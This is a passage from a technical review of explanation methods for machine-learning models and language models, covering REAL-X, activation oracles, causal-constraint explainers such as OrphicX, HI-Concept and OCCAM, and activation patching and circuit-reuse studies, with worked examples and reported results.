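In the three-bit model, suppose that $g=0$, $a=1$ and $b=0$. Showing only $a$ gives the correct output a probability of 0.75. Also showing the switch $g$ raises that probability to 1, which increases the log-probability by 0.29, so REAL-X shows the switch if $\lambda$ is below 0.29. If $b$ is 1 instead, showing $a$ and $b$ works as well as showing $a$ and $g$, so REAL-X may still leave out the switch.

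Like REAL-X, EVAL-X uses a predictor trained on random masks, but only to evaluate finished explanations. The next table gives results for the handwritten digits. In this test, the methods had to explain the digits' correct labels rather than a model's outputs, but the loophole is the same. INVASE is another method that trains its predictor alongside the explainer. BASE-X, a control, also does this but is otherwise the same as REAL-X.

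| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. On three synthetic datasets with a switch, REAL-X selected the switch every time, while the other methods selected it on 24 to 62 per cent of instances. However, up to 10.7 per cent of the features REAL-X selected were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1 per cent for INVASE.

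The comparison somewhat favours REAL-X, because it trains against the same kind of predictor that is then used to evaluate it. The 11.4 per cent figure is also less certain than it looks, because random masks almost always leave between 340 and 440 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X was trained on practically no images with only one pixel visible. However, Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against models trained separately for each set of features and found similar results.

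In a test outside this framework, two radiologists looked at the parts of 50 chest X-rays that each of four methods had selected, and ranked the methods by whether the selection was enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, BASE-X 2.29 and L2X 3.57. This shows that REAL-X selects medically relevant regions, though a model could rely on other regions.

Retraining a fresh model on the selected features, a common way to evaluate explanations, doesn't solve the problem, because the fresh model can learn the same code. The film-review results are less vulnerable because Chen and colleagues gave the ten words to the original classifier, which had never trained alongside L2X. But an explainer that can predict the classifier's output from the whole review may still select words that agree with that output, whether or not they caused it.

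FastSHAP and CXPlain avoid the loophole because neither trains a network to interpret the explainer's output. But the loophole can take other forms. Jethani and colleagues warn that an explainer which outputs a linear formula for each instance could put its prediction into the formula's constant term and leave the feature weights meaningless.

### Language models as explainers

Since 2025, researchers have also amortised explanation by training language models to give explanations in sentences instead of scores. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what information their internal features encode, how their *activations* (the numbers a model computes while processing a text) affect one another and the output, and how much particular input words influence the output. For training, they used explanations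 from existing interpretability methods as the correct answers.

After training on only tens of thousands of examples, the models could answer new questions of these kinds to some extent. A model fine-tuned to explain itself generally did better than a different model fine-tuned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to a model's privileged access to its own internals. Auditors may prefer an explainer that is independent of the model they are investigating, but using one would probably make the explanations less accurate.

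The result on bias from *Stochastic Amortization* is relevant here too. If an existing method makes a systematic error, a model trained on its explanations will probably learn the error. Testing the model on new explanations from the same method wouldn't reveal the error.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, which they call oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training data combined conversations about activations, classification tasks, and predicting the text around the point where the activations came from. They then tested the oracles on tasks far from the training data. In one test, they fine-tuned a model to play a game in which it gives hints about a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. An oracle identified the aim of the game and the word. Even oracles with narrow training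 did well on unfamiliar tasks, and adding more varied data consistently improved them.

An answer like this can state a shared cause, which scores for separate words can't do. For example, "The model is trying to make the user guess 'tree'" would explain a series of hints. But a plausible answer isn't necessarily correct, and an oracle can produce one without learning much about how the model works.

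*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) identifies one such route, called *text inversion*. The oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from the text alone. For example, if the question is whether a classifier labels a review favourable, the oracle could recover the words "not bad" and base its answer on them. That answer would usually be correct but would reveal nothing about the classifier. In the guessing game, the oracle might likewise guess the word from the hints about leaves and branches. A useful control is to give a language model only the text and see how often it gets the same answer.

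The 2026 paper also identifies problems with the conversational training data and the text-prediction exercise. It proposes using better conversations, text written by the model under study, and activations from several layers and positions, and strengthening the signal when feeding those activations to the oracle. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, the largest improvements will probably come from a better replacement for the text-prediction exercise.

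Even when an oracle reads activations correctly, its answers show only what information the activations contain, and the model may not use that information. To test whether the word "tree" causes the hints, one would have to change the model's internal representation of the word and check whether the hints change too.

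## Adding causal constraints so that the explainer finds shared causes

An amortised explainer can reproduce many separate explanations that have nothing in common, because it is trained only to match each one. Several groups have therefore changed the training objective so that an explainer scores well only if the parts or factors it selects still control the prediction when the rest of the input changes.

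### From average effects to common causes

Wu and colleagues identified the search for common causes as a major challenge by examining existing explanation methods. They found that the scores of several representative methods correspond to *average treatment effects*. In a drug trial, the average treatment effect is the average difference that taking the drug makes to a patient's outcome. *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) likewise describes LIME and Shapley scores as special cases of causal effects.

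Computing the Shapley value of "bad" in "not bad" is like running a drug trial in which the drug is the word "bad" and the patients are versions of the review with "not" present or missing. But a real trial recruits many people, while these versions all come from one review, so we can't learn anything about other reviews from the average effect across them.

Wu and colleagues want an explainer to find causes that generalise across instances and to give causally complete explanations. High scores don't guarantee completeness. In "not bad", for example, "not" has the highest Shapley value, but keeping only "not" lowers the model's output from 0.70 to 0.40 and changes its prediction from favourable to unfavourable.

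Wu and colleagues presented CIMI, an explainer with three modules, at the KDD conference in August 2023. The causal sufficiency and causal intervention modules are meant to make its explanations sufficient and generalisable, and the causal prior module makes learning easier. They report that CIMI's explanations were better than those of other methods, generalised, and helped to debug and improve models.

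### Exchanging the rest of the input

A simple way to build such constraints is to keep the selected part of an input, replace the rest with material from another input, and require the prediction to stay the same. Write $m$ for the mask that the explainer gives to input $x$, with 1 for parts to keep and 0 for parts to replace, and $x'$ for another input from the dataset. A loss of this kind is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Bigl[d\bigl(f(m\odot x+(1-m)\odot x'),\;f(x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\,|m|$$

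where $d$ measures how far two predictions differ and $\lambda$ is the price of each part kept. A training step goes as follows.

1. Draw two inputs and let the explainer choose a mask for one of them.
2. Fill the gaps with the corresponding parts of the other input.
3. Run the target model on the spliced input.
4. Adjust the explainer so that the splice gets the original prediction from fewer kept parts.

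A part that controls the prediction only in certain surroundings will fail when those surroundings change. Exchanging the surroundings also separates features that always occur together. In Janzing's example, where $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ and the function uses only $x_1$, the region "$x_2=1$" predicted the output perfectly. The output changes half the time if we keep only $x_2$ and take $x_1$ from another input, but it never changes if we keep only $x_1$.

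The three-bit model shows how the loss compares rules for selecting features. In this model, $g$ selects whether $a$ or $b$ becomes the output, and all eight inputs are equally likely.

| What the explainer keeps | Splices that change the output |
|---|---|
| Only the selected bit | 25% |
| Always $a$ and $b$ | 25% |
| Always $g$ and $a$ | 25% |
| $g$ and the selected bit | 0% |
| All three bits | 0% |

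With a suitable penalty per bit, the rule "$g$ and the selected bit" has a lower loss than every other rule in the table. It has the same loss as the more complicated rule that names $a$ and $b$ when they agree and otherwise names $g$ and the selected bit. An explainer of limited size may learn the uniform rule more easily, but the loss itself doesn't favor that rule over the more complicated one.

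Beckers distinguishes *weak* sufficiency, where the chosen values produce the outcome as long as nobody interferes with the other variables, from *direct* sufficiency, where they produce it even if someone does. The exchange approximates a test of direct sufficiency, but it tests only the interference that other inputs supply. Since the original target model evaluates each splice, the explainer also can't pass its answer to a predictor trained with it, as it could in L2X.

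### Selections that are too large and inputs that never occur

An explanation is sufficient if keeping only that part of the input preserves the prediction. The whole input always meets this condition, so sufficiency alone doesn't favour small explanations. Cai and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a chat group as sports lovers. A sufficient explanation can cover almost the whole group, including members who only like snacks. An explanation that is only necessary, meaning that removing it changes the prediction, can leave out some of the sports lovers.

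A price per part helps, but somebody has to choose the price. Cai and colleagues instead maximise the probability that an explanation $\xi$ is both necessary and sufficient. Nobody can in general compute this exactly from the two separate probabilities, so they use a lower bound:

$$\max\bigl\{0,\;P(Y_{\xi^c}\neq\hat y)+P(Y_{\xi}=\hat y)-1\bigr\}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the original prediction, $Y_\xi$ is the output when the explanation holds, and $Y_{\xi^c}$ is the output when it doesn't. Take the input $g=0$, $a=1$, $b=0$ in the three-bit model. Keeping $g$ and $a$ scores 0.67, keeping all three bits scores 0.57, and keeping only $a$ scores 0.50, so the bound selects the right pair without a penalty. If $b$ is 1 instead, $\{a,b\}$ also scores 0.67, so the two correct explanations of that input still tie.

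*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) applies similar requirements to text. The selected words should causally determine the outcome, and none should be redundant. It measures this with a probability of necessity and sufficiency for each token (a word or piece of a word).

Even a minimal sufficient selection can contain parts that look irrelevant. Suppose the film-review classifier gives "very bad" a low score. If we keep "bad" and replace "very" with the first word of "not good", we get "not bad", which scores 0.70. To pass the test, the selection must also include "very", although that word may do nothing except fill the place where "not" could go.

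The spliced inputs are the more serious problem. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) notes that explanation tools without access to a model's internals generally treat pixels as causally independent, so they allow any combination. The exchange treats the parts of an input the same way, so its splices can be as unnatural as the blacked-out brain scans that pushed a classifier towards "healthy".

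Suppose a classifier labels every unnatural-looking picture "healthy". Then any patch of a healthy patient's scan that makes the splices look unnatural passes the test, whatever the patch shows. For a scan with a tumour, the explainer would have to keep enough of the scan to make the splices look natural. Both explanations would hold on many inputs, but they would describe the classifier's reaction to splices.

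### Generative causal explanations

In *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020) avoid splices by training a variational autoencoder to produce realistic inputs. This network compresses each picture into a few numbers, called *latent factors*, and redraws the picture from them. They divide the factors into $\alpha$, which should control the classifier's output, and $\beta$, which should describe everything else.

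Write $h$ for the part of the network that draws pictures, $X$ for the real pictures and $Y$ for the classifier's output. Training maximises

$$I(\alpha;Y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{D}\bigl(p(h(\alpha,\beta)),\,p(X)\bigr)$$

The term $\mathcal{D}$ increases as the generated pictures get closer to the distribution of real ones. Without it, the factors could describe combinations that never occur. For example, an explanation could imply that an applicant would have got a loan with a negative number of late payments. The other term, $I(\alpha;Y)$, is the mutual information between $\alpha$ and the output. L2X also maximises mutual information, but it chooses different features for each instance, whereas this method uses the same factors for the whole dataset.

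Mutual information normally measures correlation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues interpret it causally by assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are independent and that nothing in the model causes them. Setting $\alpha$ to a value then gives the same distribution of $Y$ as observing that value. They state that this interpretation depends on these modelling decisions.

They prefer information to an average effect because an average effect captures only part of how the output depends on a factor. But mutual information can also miss a switch. In the three-bit model, $I(g;Y)$ is zero because $g$ by itself doesn't help predict the output. They also discuss a conditional version, $I(\alpha;Y\mid\beta)$, which does detect the switch: it is half a bit for $g$ when $a$ and $b$ are the other factors.

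A learned factor can represent "the selected bit" as a single cause, which a score for each input bit cannot. Let $\alpha$ be the value of the selected bit, and let $\beta$ contain the switch and the value of the other bit. These factors are independent, they generate all eight inputs with the right frequencies, and $\alpha$ completely determines the output. The method could therefore discover $\alpha$ without anybody first assigning roles to the bits. A person who varied $\alpha$ would see $a$ change in some inputs and $b$ in others, and would still have to work out that $g$ determines which one changes.

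This solution is also partly trivial, because $\alpha$ equals the output. For any classifier, a factor that encodes the predicted class gets a high score. We learn from such a factor by varying it and seeing what else changes in the picture.

For a linear classifier and normally distributed data, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that $\alpha$ points in the direction the classifier responds to, and that the $\beta$ factors are perpendicular to it. For a classifier that requires two conditions at once, the explanation depends partly on $\lambda$, which the analyst chooses. With a small $\lambda$, both $\alpha$ factors point towards the region where both conditions hold. With a larger $\lambda$, they separate, because together they have to represent the data.

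The selection procedure first adds $\beta$ factors until the generated data stop improving. It then converts these into $\alpha$ factors one at a time, raising $\lambda$ to keep the data realistic, until the information about the output stops rising.

The method was tested on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, with one $\alpha$ factor and seven $\beta$ factors. Varying $\alpha$ changed the strokes that distinguish the digits, and so changed the classification. Varying the $\beta$ factors changed the slant and thickness of the writing but not the classification. Heatmaps from LIME, SHAP and L2X can't separate a stroke's shape from its thickness, because both involve the same pixels.

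The other experiment explained a classifier of T-shirts, dresses and coats using two $\alpha$ factors and four $\beta$ factors. Randomizing an $\alpha$ factor substantially reduced the classifier's accuracy, while randomizing a $\beta$ factor had a negligible effect. This is good evidence that the method separates what affects the classifier's predictions from what doesn't. However, both tasks are small and visually simple, and a person still had to look at the pictures and say what each factor meant.

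Keeping inputs realistic can also hide which features a model uses. In Janzing's example, a generator that has learned that $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ will change both together, so nobody can tell from its factor that the function ignores $x_2$. The exchange could separate them because it allowed unnatural inputs. A developer checking for a shortcut may need both methods, one to find a candidate factor and the other to determine which part of it the model uses.

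### OrphicX

*OrphicX* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to graph neural networks. Its team includes the researchers who built Gem, which they now criticise for treating a graph's edges as independent. OrphicX gives every node two sets of latent factors, $Z_c$ for causal features and $Z_s$ for spurious ones. Both sets together must reconstruct the graph's connections, while $Z_c$ alone produces a mask that selects the explanatory subgraph.

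Graphs raise an extra difficulty because their nodes have attributes, such as the type of each atom in a molecule. According to Lin and colleagues, the attributes $X$ affect both the generated graph and the prediction, and can therefore make a factor look influential when it isn't. They correct for this with the *backdoor adjustment*, a standard formula in causal inference:

$$P\bigl(y\mid do(Z_c)\bigr)=\sum_X P(y\mid Z_c,X)\,P(X)$$

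The notation $do(Z_c)$ means setting $Z_c$ by intervention. The formula weights each set of attributes by how common it is overall, rather than by how common it is alongside $Z_c$. Suppose nitrogen-rich molecules make up half of a dataset but 90 per cent of the molecules with a certain factor. If the target model outputs "mutagenic" for 80 per cent of nitrogen-rich molecules with that factor and 40 per cent of other molecules with it, simple conditioning gives a 76 per cent probability of "mutagenic", while the adjustment gives 60 per cent.

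To estimate the formula, OrphicX draws attributes from the dataset, samples spurious factors, generates graphs and runs the target model on them. The attributes and latent factors in one calculation can come from different graphs, so this is again an exchange between instances, and it might create chemically impossible molecules.

The training loss has four terms:

$$-I(Z_c\to y)+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{VGAE}}+\lambda_2\frac{\lVert A_c\rVert_1}{\lVert A\rVert_1}+\lambda_3\,\text{KL}\bigl(f(G_c),f(G)\bigr)$$

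The first term rewards the influence of the causal factors, as measured with the adjustment. The second keeps the latent factors close to the data. The third is the share of the graph's edges that the explanation keeps. The fourth penalises any difference between the model's outputs for the explanatory subgraph $G_c$ and the full graph $G$.

Lin and colleagues compared OrphicX with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and Gem on two artificial datasets with known explanations and two collections of molecules, MUTAG and NCI1. They report that OrphicX significantly outperformed the other methods. OrphicX needs the target model's outputs and gradients but, unlike PGExplainer, does not need the model's internal values.

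OrphicX gives the user a subgraph for each graph. The latent factors are common to the dataset, but people can't interpret them directly, so the user still has to look for patterns that recur across the subgraphs. The method therefore comes closer to selecting edges consistently than to stating a shared cause.

### Causal proxy models

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs, when the inputs are text, is to have people rewrite them. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second model to imitate the target model on original and rewritten texts. They used CEBaB, a dataset of 15,089 texts made up of 2,299 restaurant reviews and their edited versions. In each edit, a person changed what the review conveys about food, service, noise or ambiance and tried to leave everything else alone.

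Suppose we edit a review $x$ so that it describes the service as bad instead of good, producing $\tilde x$. The proxy learns to match the target model's output $f(x)$ on the original review. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried two ways of training the proxy so that it could also output $f(\tilde x)$ without being given the edited text.

- In the input version, the proxy receives $x$ and an added token that stands for "service becomes negative".
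- In the hidden-state version, a fixed slice of the proxy's internal numbers is reserved for service. The proxy processes another review that describes bad service, and the trainer copies that review's slice into the run on $x$.

The hidden-state version makes the exchange inside a network rather than in the input. The review that supplies the slice can differ from $x$ in every other respect, so the proxy has to use the slice to store what matters about service and nothing else. As a result, the same slice represents service in every review.

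The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and actual change in the target model's five output scores, using edited reviews kept out of training. For a BERT language model fine-tuned to rate reviews, the best earlier result was 0.74. Both versions of the proxy reduced it to 0.45 after training on human edits.

Human edits are expensive. A cheaper method is to pair each review with an existing one that has the desired rating for service and matches it on the other three concepts. With these pairs, the input version's error was 0.63. Adding the human edits to a simpler explainer's training data only reduced its error from 0.74 to 0.73, which suggests that the input version's gain came from training on the counterfactual outputs and not merely from having more text.

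The proxies also classified reviews about as well as the models they imitated, so a developer could deploy the proxy instead. The hidden-state proxy for BERT had an error of 0.38 when used to explain itself. When the researchers traced its output back to individual words through the slice for noise, "loud" stood out. The slice for service highlighted "friendly" and "waiter", but also "delicious", which is about food.

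Training created the service slice in the proxy, so the target model may not have one and may instead spread the same information over many parts. Only the proxy's predicted effects, not its internal organisation, are evidence about the target model. The method also can't discover causes outside the four concepts that people chose. In the experiments, every proxy started as a copy of the target model's weights, which an outside auditor seldom has.

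A more direct alternative is to have a language model write the edited review and then run the target model on it. Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tried this with GPT-3, a 2020 model. Given human edits as examples, GPT-3 usually did slightly worse than their best proxy, but for one older type of network its error was 0.49, against 0.54 for the hidden-state proxy. Current language models follow such instructions far better, so direct rewriting is probably the better choice unless it is too slow or expensive.

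### HI-Concept

*Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces HI-Concept, a method that learns concepts through training. It splits a language model at one of its last layers and learns a few directions in the space of that layer's activations. It describes each text by how strongly its activations match each direction, then reconstructs the activations from this description. The rest of the model turns the reconstruction into a prediction.

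Three of the losses keep the reconstruction accurate, preserve the original predictions and make the concepts distinct. The fourth rewards concepts that make a large difference when removed:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cau}}=-\sum_{c\in S}\sum_{x\in D}\bigl|\hat f(x)-\hat f(x\text{ without }c)\bigr|$$

Here $\hat f$ is the prediction from the reconstruction, $S$ is a random set of concepts and $D$ is the training set. The loss uses absolute values, so opposite effects don't cancel, and a concept can score high without having the same effect on every input.

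Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews and news articles. The table shows their results for Llama, a language model with seven billion parameters, on news articles. The last column is the average change in the share of recovered predictions when one of ten concepts is removed.

| Method | Predictions recovered | Change on removing a concept |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 85.4% | 0.03 points |
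| ConceptSHAP | 17.0% | 2.8 points |
| HI-Concept | 81.5% | 27.8 points |

ConceptSHAP, an earlier method without the causal loss, recovers so few predictions that removing a concept can't reduce the number much further. PCA, a standard way of summarising data by a few directions, is a more informative comparison. It recovers slightly more predictions than the explainer with the causal loss, but removing any single direction has little effect on them.

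HI-Concept does better on this measure partly because it is trained to increase almost the same quantity. Removing the causal loss for BERT on the news articles left recovery at 99.9 per cent but cut the average change from 10.5 to 3.0 points, so the loss works as designed. This doesn't show that the target model normally uses these concepts, because the effects pass through a reconstruction trained to make them large.

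Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by showing people 100 news articles and asking them to predict the model's classification. Their accuracy was 72.5 per cent without help and 80.5 per cent when they saw the articles again with HI-Concept's highlighted words and keywords. With ConceptSHAP's explanations it fell to 68.5 per cent, so seeing the articles twice can't account for the improvement. Helping people predict the model is close to what a shared cause should do, although the participants also saw highlights specific to each article.

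The concepts may work only in combination. When Zhao and colleagues added them one at a time for another language model, T5, the share of recovered predictions stayed at zero for the first five concepts, then rose to about 50 per cent with the sixth and 99 per cent with the seventh. This looks more like a threshold than the gradual improvement they describe as the general pattern. A list giving a separate effect for each concept would not show this.

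### Successors and where the methods stand

HI-Concept assumes that the concepts don't cause one another. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) instead uses an explicit causal model of the concepts, either one based on expert knowledge or the set of all models consistent with the data. Sani et al., in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, learn a causal graph by querying the target model. The graph allows for unmeasured causes that link features, and can separate features that influence the predictions from those that are merely associated with them. *Concept Level Model Interpretation From the Causal Aspect* (2023) detects concepts automatically and ranks them by their causal effect.

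*OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) scores concepts without training an explainer. A language model that accepts images lists the concepts in a photograph, a second model finds the region each one occupies, and a third removes the region and paints in a plausible background. The concept's score is how much the classifier's confidence falls, which is an individual effect with the painted background as the baseline. OCCAM stores every score in a database that an analyst can query for the average effect of a concept on a class.

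This method needs only the classifier's outputs, and its vocabulary is open, unlike that of the concept explanations by Canizales and colleagues. Russo and colleagues describe the improvement over earlier concept-based methods as moderate. Their evaluation of concept removal used 15,380 images for each classifier.

One of their examples shows why the averages need careful interpretation. For photographs of macaws, removing "parrot", "macaw" or "plumage" had a very large average effect, and removing "beak" or "eye" had a very small one. The classifier could still rely mainly on the beak and eyes. Removing "parrot" presumably removes both along with the rest of the bird, and if the classifier can use either one in place of the other, removing only one would change little.

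Other recent work has moved away from separate explainers. Urbaniak and colleagues explain individual predictions by sampling both the candidate causes and the variables to hold fixed. Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, in *From Black-box to Causal-box*, study which kinds of model let us answer counterfactual questions from the model and observational data. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) examines directions for 50 concepts inside language models. It splits each direction's approximate effect into the three factors in its title, which could help explain why some directions have large effects and others have little.

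The older designs remain useful for deciding what kind of explanation one can get from the access one has.

| Design | Main assumption | What it needs | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between inputs | Parts of different inputs can be combined | Outputs for spliced inputs, usually gradients | A consistent way of selecting parts |
| Generative causal explanations | The latent factors are independent | Gradients and a generative model | Factors shared by the dataset |
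| OrphicX | Node attributes are the confounder | Gradients and a graph generator | A subgraph for each graph |
| Causal proxy models | The chosen concepts are the right ones | Counterfactual text, and in practice the model's weights | Shared concepts, with an effect for each text |
| HI-Concept | Concepts don't cause one another | Internal activations and gradients | Concepts shared by the dataset |
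| OCCAM | Painting over a region removes only that concept | Outputs and three other trained models | Average effects of named concepts |

An auditor who can only query a model would have to start with something like OCCAM, or with an exchange that searches for masks without gradients. A developer with full access can instead learn the factors, and might find a cause that nobody thought to name.

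Anyone who learns a factor must then make sure that an experiment could refute the claim about it. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) proves that every way of matching real actions to interventions in a causal model is either circular or lacks at least one of a set of desirable properties. Under a circular matching, every model that fits the observed data also counts as right about interventions, so no experiment can refute it. For example, if "changing the loops of the digit" is defined as whatever the generator does when $\alpha$ changes, nobody can show that $\alpha$ has the wrong name. A real test would be to close the loops of some 3s by hand, without using the generator, and see whether the classifier calls them 8s.

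## Finding a mechanism that language models reuse across prompts

A factor that an explainer learns may exist only in the explainer. Researchers with access to a language model's internals can instead look for parts of the model that produce the same behaviour on many prompts. If the same few parts produced it every time, they would be a shared cause, which researchers could test by switching them off.

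The models in this section are *transformers*, which keep a list of numbers for each token of the prompt and update the lists layer by layer. Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from one token's list to another's, and an *MLP block*, which transforms each list separately. Every component reads the lists and adds its output to them, so it can affect any later component. We can therefore draw the model as a graph, with the components as nodes and an *edge* wherever one component uses another's output. A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces a behaviour when the rest is disabled.

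### Activation patching on one prompt

*Activation patching* replaces some of a model's activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. Its other names include causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts and three runs.

1. Run "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
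2. Run "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one.

If the third run's output shifts towards "Paris", the replaced activation was sufficient to produce that answer in the Colosseum prompt. Researchers often measure the shift with the *logit difference*, the model's raw score for one answer minus its raw score for the other. Suppose "Paris" minus "Rome" is 5 in the first run, −5 in the second and 1 in the third. The patch moved the logit difference by 6 of the 10 points between the two prompts, or 60 per cent.

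Patching in the other direction, from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, tests whether an activation is necessary. This test can miss information that two heads both carry, because patching one head leaves the information in the other, just as deleting one of two synonyms from a review leaves the other synonym.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the choice of output measure and altered prompt could lead to quite different conclusions about which components are important. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that patching one component at a time omits two interventions needed to test directly whether an attention head's effect carries over.

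### From one prompt to one circuit per task

Patching needs a separate run for every component or edge, and a model with eight billion parameters has around a million edges. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate all the effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes slopes. For an edge $e$ carrying activation $a_e$, the estimate is

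$$s(e) = \bigl[a_e(x_1) - a_e(x_0)\bigr]\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $x_1$ is the original prompt, $x_0$ is the altered one, and $M$ is the output measure, such as the logit difference. The formula multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of $M$, so it is exact only if the slope is constant. Suppose $M = a^2$ and the activation $a$ rises from 0 to 1. The true change in $M$ is 1, but the slope at the start is 0, so the estimate is 0. A later method, EAP-IG, averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With points at $a = 0$, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the average slope is 0.75, and more points bring the estimate closer to 1.

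To explain a task rather than a single prompt, researchers usually collect many prompts, average each edge's scores over them, and keep the smallest set of top-scoring edges that reproduces the model's behaviour well enough. A much-studied task is *indirect object identification*, in which the model should complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" with "Mary".

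The usual test of the resulting circuit $C$ is its faithfulness score,

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(G)$ is the logit difference of the whole model, $m(C)$ the logit difference with everything outside the circuit disabled, and $m(\varnothing)$ the logit difference with the circuit disabled as well. If these are 4, 3 and −1, the score is 4/5, or 0.8. Many studies accept a circuit that scores at least 0.8 on held-out prompts.

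*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that this procedure assumes the model handles every prompt in the same way. No step checks this, and the procedure returns one circuit even if the assumption is false. Averages can hide a deciding factor here, as they hid the switch $g$ in the three-bit model.

### Whether the same components recur

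If a model handled every prompt the same way, the circuits for different prompts should consist of mostly the same parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on five models with two to four billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about colours, and two sets of science questions, one easy and one hard.

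For each task they took 1,000 prompts and defined the circuit $C_i$ of prompt $i$ as the highest-scoring 10 per cent of components. The task's circuit $S_P$ contains every component that appears in at least a share $P$ of these circuits. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse}@P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_P \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

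For example, suppose three prompts have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B}, and $P$ is 50 per cent. The task's circuit is {A, B}, the three shares are 1, ½ and 1, and reuse is 0.83.

Li and Subramani computed this for whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) and for single neurons inside MLP blocks. They used two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP. RelP replaces the slope with layer-wise relevance propagation. They also measured *specificity* by disabling circuits and recording the drop in accuracy. The specificity gap is the drop in a task's accuracy from disabling its own circuit, minus the average drop from disabling the other five tasks' circuits.

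| Measure ($P$ = 50%) | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Components recur across circuits far more often than they would by chance. If the circuits were random, each component would appear in about 10 per cent of them, and almost none would appear in 50 per cent or more. Under EAP-IG, components that appear in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts make up 38.5 per cent of a prompt's circuit on average.

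Disabling the circuit for one task, such as addition, hurts the model's performance on that task hardly more than disabling the circuit for another, such as science questions. On average, EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks share 56 per cent of their combined components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six tasks' circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. Components like these may be necessary for the model to do anything at all, in which case they recur on every prompt without explaining any particular task.

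A small gap could also arise if disabling any circuit damaged the model too badly to leave a measurable difference. Li and Subramani partly addressed this by disabling only the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Disabling those exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, disabling the exclusive components did about as much damage to other tasks as to their own, or more.

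Disabling a task's neuron circuit, by contrast, usually damages that task far more than disabling another task's circuit does, although disabling the circuit for indirect object identification had no effect on accuracy. But few of the neurons in a task's circuit recur from prompt to prompt. Researchers hoped sparse autoencoder features would be both consistent across prompts and specific to a task, but in a preliminary test on one model, the features behaved much like neurons.

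Which components appear to recur also depends partly on the scoring method. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.23, where *overlap* is the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts in either circuit. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues tested the assumption behind averaging by deliberately violating it. They ran circuit discovery on an equal mix of prompts from two tasks. In one case, the tasks were addition and *entity binding*, where the prompt lists the object in each box and the model has to name the object in a particular box. The table gives faithfulness on held-out prompts for circuits with 5 per cent of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

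| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits don't work on each other's task, so the tasks rely on different mechanisms. The circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28 per cent were also in both single-task circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither. The procedure had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and the faithfulness score didn't show this.

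The same could happen unnoticed within a single task. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter but keeping the rule for the right answer. For example, one variant of indirect object identification has three people instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants in three models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the transferred circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise.

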